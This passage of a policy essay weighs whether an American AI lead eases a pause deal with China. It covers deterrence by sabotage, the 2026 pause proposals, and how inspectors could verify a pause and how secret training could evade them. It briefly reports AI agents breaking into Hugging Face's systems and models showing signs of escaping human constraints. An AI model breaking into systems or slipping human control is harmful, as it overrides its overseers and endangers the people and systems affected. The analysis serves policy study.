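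He answers the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped create the electric car companies Tesla and BYD. On the third, he expects unregulated AI to spread tools for propaganda and hacking, then tools for biological weapons, and finally to leave countries rushing to deploy systems they cannot control. Both countries become less safe because each treats the other's haste as a reason to drop its own rules.

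Abiri's first point needs some care, because percentage gaps are a poor measure of a lead. Individual American capabilities spread within months, but the United States has stayed ahead for years. His second point rests largely on research about pollution rules, as he acknowledges in his notes. A carmaker can take years to adapt, whereas an AI developer has weeks.

Those who want lighter rules can also cite the short lead. If America is only four months ahead, a month's delay would shrink the lead by a quarter. The White House credits American success partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and Trump has complained of 50 discordant state standards. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, takes a more moderate position. It supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point because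 the technology changes too fast for detailed rules.

These replies are much better arguments against pauses and licences than against disclosure. Publishing a summary of tests that a company has already run takes almost no time, and Alexander estimated that laws like California's would shorten a lead of one to two years by a few days. New York rewrote its act to match California's more closely, so the two states' laws hardly conflict. The complaint about conflicting state laws would be stronger if 47 more states each added their own deadlines and definitions. As for secrets that might help China, SB 53 lets companies redact anything that would endanger trade secrets, their cybersecurity or national security, and China cannot learn much from a confidential report to a state office without stealing it.

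The best reply to Abiri is that American rules do nothing about Chinese models. No California disclosure law would have stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But that is also a reason for American developers to disclose. Anthropic announced in April 2026 what Mythos Preview could do, and by November anyone could download a Chinese model that was about as good at hacking. The announcement gave software maintainers seven months' notice. If Anthropic had kept quiet to protect its lead, many of them would first have heard of the danger when the Chinese model was released.

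## Whether an American lead makes agreement with China easier

A pause that covered both countries' developers would need China's agreement. Some Americans expect a long lead to help them get it, because China would gain less by racing and there would be more time to negotiate. Others expect a long lead to make China race harder, distrust any pause that kept it in second place, or attack before the lead became permanent. In 2026 the two governments talked about AI repeatedly, but neither promised to slow down.

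### Offering a deal from in front

Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to race until it was clearly going to win, and only then to offer China a deal. Under his terms, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. Fist and colleagues argue more mildly that a longer lead gives Washington more leverage and more time to manage risks, while researchers work on ways to check that both sides keep an agreement. Anthropic also argues that democracies have to lead if they are to shape the rules.

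A longer American lead could make China more willing to accept a deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, and a share of the benefits under a deal at 60. If China has a 30% chance of winning, racing is worth 30, so it should take the deal if it is at least 50% sure that Washington will keep its word. If a longer American lead cuts China's chance of winning to 5%, racing is worth only 5, and China needs to be only about 8% sure.

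But a longer lead also makes the promise harder to believe, because China could do little if it were years behind and Washington broke it. China also has alternatives to racing, such as sabotaging the American project. If it valued sabotage at 20, it would have to be at least 33% sure that Washington would keep the promise, however far behind China was.

Rendall and colleagues point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to wait quietly while the United States pulls ahead. It also requires an American government that still wants a safety agreement after winning the race. They see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control. An American monopoly could also help a would-be dictator at home.

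An agreement could also take longer to negotiate than the lead lasts. The United States and the Soviet Union first held talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1981 and signed a treaty with inspections six years later. Even the lead of one to two years that Anthropic hopes for would be shorter than that, so negotiators would have to start well before the United States reached the winning position that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

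### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would not let any country win such a race. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because the other could still destroy it. Their argument has four steps:

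1. A country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all the others, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. Rivals would therefore see an all-out attempt to build it as a threat to their survival, however it turned out.
3. They could stop the attempt, because AI projects depend on large data centres, power supplies and staff, all of which are open to attack.
4. Every country knows this, so none makes the attempt.

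A rival could start by spying, then secretly damage a training run through hackers or an employee. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or power stations with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other what would provoke an attack, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections, so that nobody attacks by mistake.

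On this view, a long American lead would do more to provoke China than to persuade it. Both sides would negotiate because each could wreck the other's project.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has an important weakness. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas China would have to notice gradual progress inside American companies and strike first. Rendall and colleagues add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks may not do enough damage, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over research that looks harmless. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

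The longer the American lead, the less sabotage can do to close it. If China secretly ruined three months of American training, it would halve a six-month lead but only cut an 18-month lead to 15 months. China would have to do far more damage to close the longer gap, and it could hardly hide that. A long lead could therefore make small, deniable attacks pointless and leave China to choose between accepting that it is behind and risking a war.

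### Whether China is racing for the same prize

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, writes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). But in a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he grants that AI might one day allow a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

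Rendall and colleagues find several facts that fit his view. Neither country has kept AI as secret as nuclear weapons were kept during the arms race, and Chinese leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying about a race comes from American technology companies, which benefit if US officials believe there is one. The US government has not consistently acted as if it were racing, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. China's national "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mainly aims to spread AI through industry and public services.

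Some Chinese companies want superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described a path to it in which AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself until it surpassed them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said his company's goal is human-level AI. These statements refute the claim that only Americans have such ambitions, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese state wants. Alibaba rents out computing power, so Wu has a commercial reason to predict that the world will need much more of it.

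A November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, is better evidence of what officials have begun to take seriously. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay doesn't establish government policy, but it presents superintelligence as a danger rather than a prize to win.

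Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that China's government had not joined a race for superintelligence by 2025, but Chinese leaders may still be giving the subject serious thought. If they fear an intelligence explosion, they have a reason of their own to agree to limits, but also a stronger reason to sabotage an American project that seemed close to causing one.

The Center for American Progress argues that the Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and that an uncontrolled AI could threaten its rule by causing chaos across the country. It suspects that Beijing trusts its own companies and worries more about an American developer rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, a longer American lead would increase China's desire for American restraint but not its willingness to restrain itself.

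### The proposals of summer 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, Anthropic argued for a verified international slowdown. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97%, although people had chosen the problem and how to score it. Anthropic concluded that AI might come to design its own successors, and that the world should be able to slow down or pause if this happened too fast.

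Anthropic also explained that such a pause would be fragile because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses the same equipment as ordinary computing. "The incentive to defect quietly is enormous", it wrote, because a developer that secretly continued while the others stopped could take the lead. Any agreement would also have to state what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

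In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Goldstein (2026) notes that the word "China" never appears in Anthropic's discussion. He considers China the largest obstacle to a pause and argues that Beijing has shown interest in safeguards mostly to reduce the American advantage. That could be true of some Chinese officials, but he cites no evidence for it, and China could want both safer AI and a smaller American lead.

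Chinese experts suspected Anthropic's motives in much the same way. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) observes that the company had filed for a share sale three days before it published the report, and that it released Fable 5 five days afterwards. The Fudan analysts also doubt that anyone could enforce a pause:

- Companies can train models covertly in private data centres, and outsiders can hardly detect a new algorithm.
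- On May 1, the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight companies to run advanced AI on its classified networks, where foreign inspectors could not follow.
- Developers would produce several generations of models while diplomats negotiated.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also work on AI.

The point about classified networks is good, and American discussions of Chinese cheating tend to leave it out. The point about thousands of developers is weaker, because a pause at the frontier would have to cover only those with enough chips to reach the frontier, perhaps a dozen.

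On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading American companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text and an early count, in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and, according to Fortune (2026), Meta.

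The employees wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same month that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the letter, thought an agreement could begin with just the United States and China. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a ban on superintelligence, complained that the letter played down the danger. The letter's cautious wording probably explains why so many senior people signed, but it also allowed both governments to ignore the hard question of when to use the tools.

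### What Washington and Beijing said and signed

According to the Center for American Progress, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV published a post before the September summit that set two conditions for talks. Observers took the post as a signal from the government. Washington would have to separate genuine security threats from competition in technology, and show that any rules also bound American companies, for example through outside audits. CCTV also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of AI abilities that could cause serious harm. President Xi Jinping had called for AI to remain "always under human control" at the launch of a new Chinese-led AI organisation.

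On September 8, Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because the Chinese would not. This was nearly the same as CCTV's second condition with the countries reversed, since each side wanted the other to move first. The think tank saw some hope in Bessent's reasoning, because a Chinese offer to pause would remove his objection. Bessent was also predicting what China would do, and Washington had not tested that prediction by proposing a pause.

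Amodei published his plan for pacing four days later. The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese tabloid, called it a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI and keep China out of global rule-making. It also warned that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The tabloid had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei proposed global coordination and tighter chip controls on China in the same essay. A government reading both proposals could easily conclude that the pause was another way to keep it behind. But the editorial did not offer a Chinese pause in exchange for chips, so it is not evidence that lifting the controls would be enough to secure one.

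President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown on September 14, treating the American lead as a reason against one. "Whoever wins AI wins", he said, adding that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it there.

Xi made a state visit to the United States later that month. Afterwards the US government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House put the incident channel in a fact sheet, which Amodei praised in his November essay. If an American model broke into Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation through this channel could stop Beijing from mistaking an accident for an attack. But the channel only helps after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't restrict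 AI training in either country.

The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down these calls soon afterwards, at about the time he announced the White House Accord with six American companies.

The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account repeated that AI should stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

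| Subject | What officials said | What they put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| AI incidents | The two countries will have a reporting channel | A White House fact sheet |
| Human control of AI | China says AI must always stay under it | China's account of the Shenzhen talks |
| Military decisions | Bessent says humans must always take part | Nothing |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump says both sides want some | No details |
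| Pausing or pacing | Bessent says the United States cannot pause | Nothing |

The two countries had previously agreed to more in writing. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that commitment. They gave up little by making it, because neither wanted to hand the decision to a machine, but a pause would require both to give up a great deal.

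The American lead shrank in 2026, yet the two governments discussed AI more seriously than in 2025. These events do not support the idea that a longer lead makes China more willing to negotiate. The break-ins by American models are a more likely reason for the more serious talks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the United States could greatly influence China just by showing honestly what it is observing and how it is responding. The United States can do that whatever the size of its lead.

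### What inspectors could check

An agreement to pause would have to depend on things that inspectors can find and count. Chips are the easiest, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Goldstein considers a pause unenforceable unless someone monitors the chip supply chain. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they use a lot of power and give off heat that satellites can detect. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing.

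Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of the training. Inspectors would pick some chips at random and check that their fingerprints matched the records. They could also repeat short stretches of training to confirm that the records were genuine.

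Random checks work well on chips that a country has declared. Suppose it declares a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them for forbidden training. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the chance that they find none of the 10,000 is 0.99^300, or about 5%. But checking more declared chips would not help inspectors find smuggled chips that the country never declared.

| What inspectors check | How they could check it | What could stay hidden |
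|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, devices that report location | Smuggled chips, older stocks, secret production |
| Data centres | Satellites, power use, visits | Small sites, military sites, the work being done inside |
| Training runs | Fingerprints from chips, records, repeated training | Runs on undeclared chips, training disguised as customer use |
| Research | Evaluators working inside companies | New ideas, small experiments |

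A forbidden training run need not be very large. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that speed, a run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would take about 32,000 chips three months and draw some 45 megawatts, as much as a large town. Inspectors could probably find a new site of that size, but might not notice the same work inside a much larger data centre that already served customers. On Epoch AI's estimate, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking would have taken about 1,300 H100s three months, and that many chips would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

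Reinforcement learning makes training easier to disguise as serving customers, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does for customers. Better algorithms would shrink the hidden site further each year, so an agreement that was easy to check in 2027 could be very hard to check in 2030.

Inspections can also reduce the leader's advantage. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI proposes to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. It accepts that this would give up the American lead and that inspectors might learn sensitive information. If the lead comes mostly from better algorithms, as Kaplan's figures suggest, an inspector who studied American training records could learn the most valuable part of it. Shavit's fingerprints reduce this danger because inspectors can use them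 to confirm a record without seeing the model, although somebody still has to examine some of the records directly.

### How much cheating a lead could absorb

A lead gives its owner a margin for error. Suppose both countries pause, and the follower secretly continues at a fraction v of its normal speed. If the leader is L months ahead, the follower draws level after

L / v months

The value of v depends on what the follower can hide. Tadepalli's formula for research speed, which combines labour and computing power, gives rough figures. The table assumes that the leader keeps its side of the agreement and does not notice what the follower hides.

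| What the secret project uses | Speed | Erases a 6-month lead in | Erases an 18-month lead in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of chips, 10% of researchers | 10% | 60 months | 180 months |
| 25% of chips, 25% of researchers | 25% | 24 months | 72 months |
| 10% of chips, all researchers | 35% | 17 months | 51 months |
| All chips, all researchers | 100% | 6 months | 18 months |

Even imperfect inspections can protect a leader. With a six-month lead, the United States could tolerate a Chinese project that hid a tenth of China's chips, if inspectors found it within about a year. A small project is also hard to staff in secret, because colleagues and foreign intelligence agencies notice when well-known researchers disappear, though secrecy will become easier as AI does more of the research.

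China would have no such margin. If the United States cheated by continuing AI development at 35% of its normal speed for a year, a six-month lead would grow to more than ten months. Suppose Chinese leaders believed that a 12-month lead would become permanent. Their inspectors would have about 17 months to catch the cheating if the United States started six months ahead, but less than six months if it started ten months ahead.

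A longer American lead therefore makes a pause safer for the United States and lets Washington accept weaker inspections. It also makes an agreement to pause harder for China to sign, and gives Beijing reason to demand stricter inspections, including inside American military networks.

The margin also protects the United States only against being overtaken. A secret project could lose control of its model while it was still behind, especially if it had to hide its work from its own country's safety researchers. If the two countries paused when the American leader reached a dangerous level, a secret Chinese project six months behind would reach that level after the same 17 months at 35% speed. The United States would still be level or ahead, but that would not contain the Chinese model.
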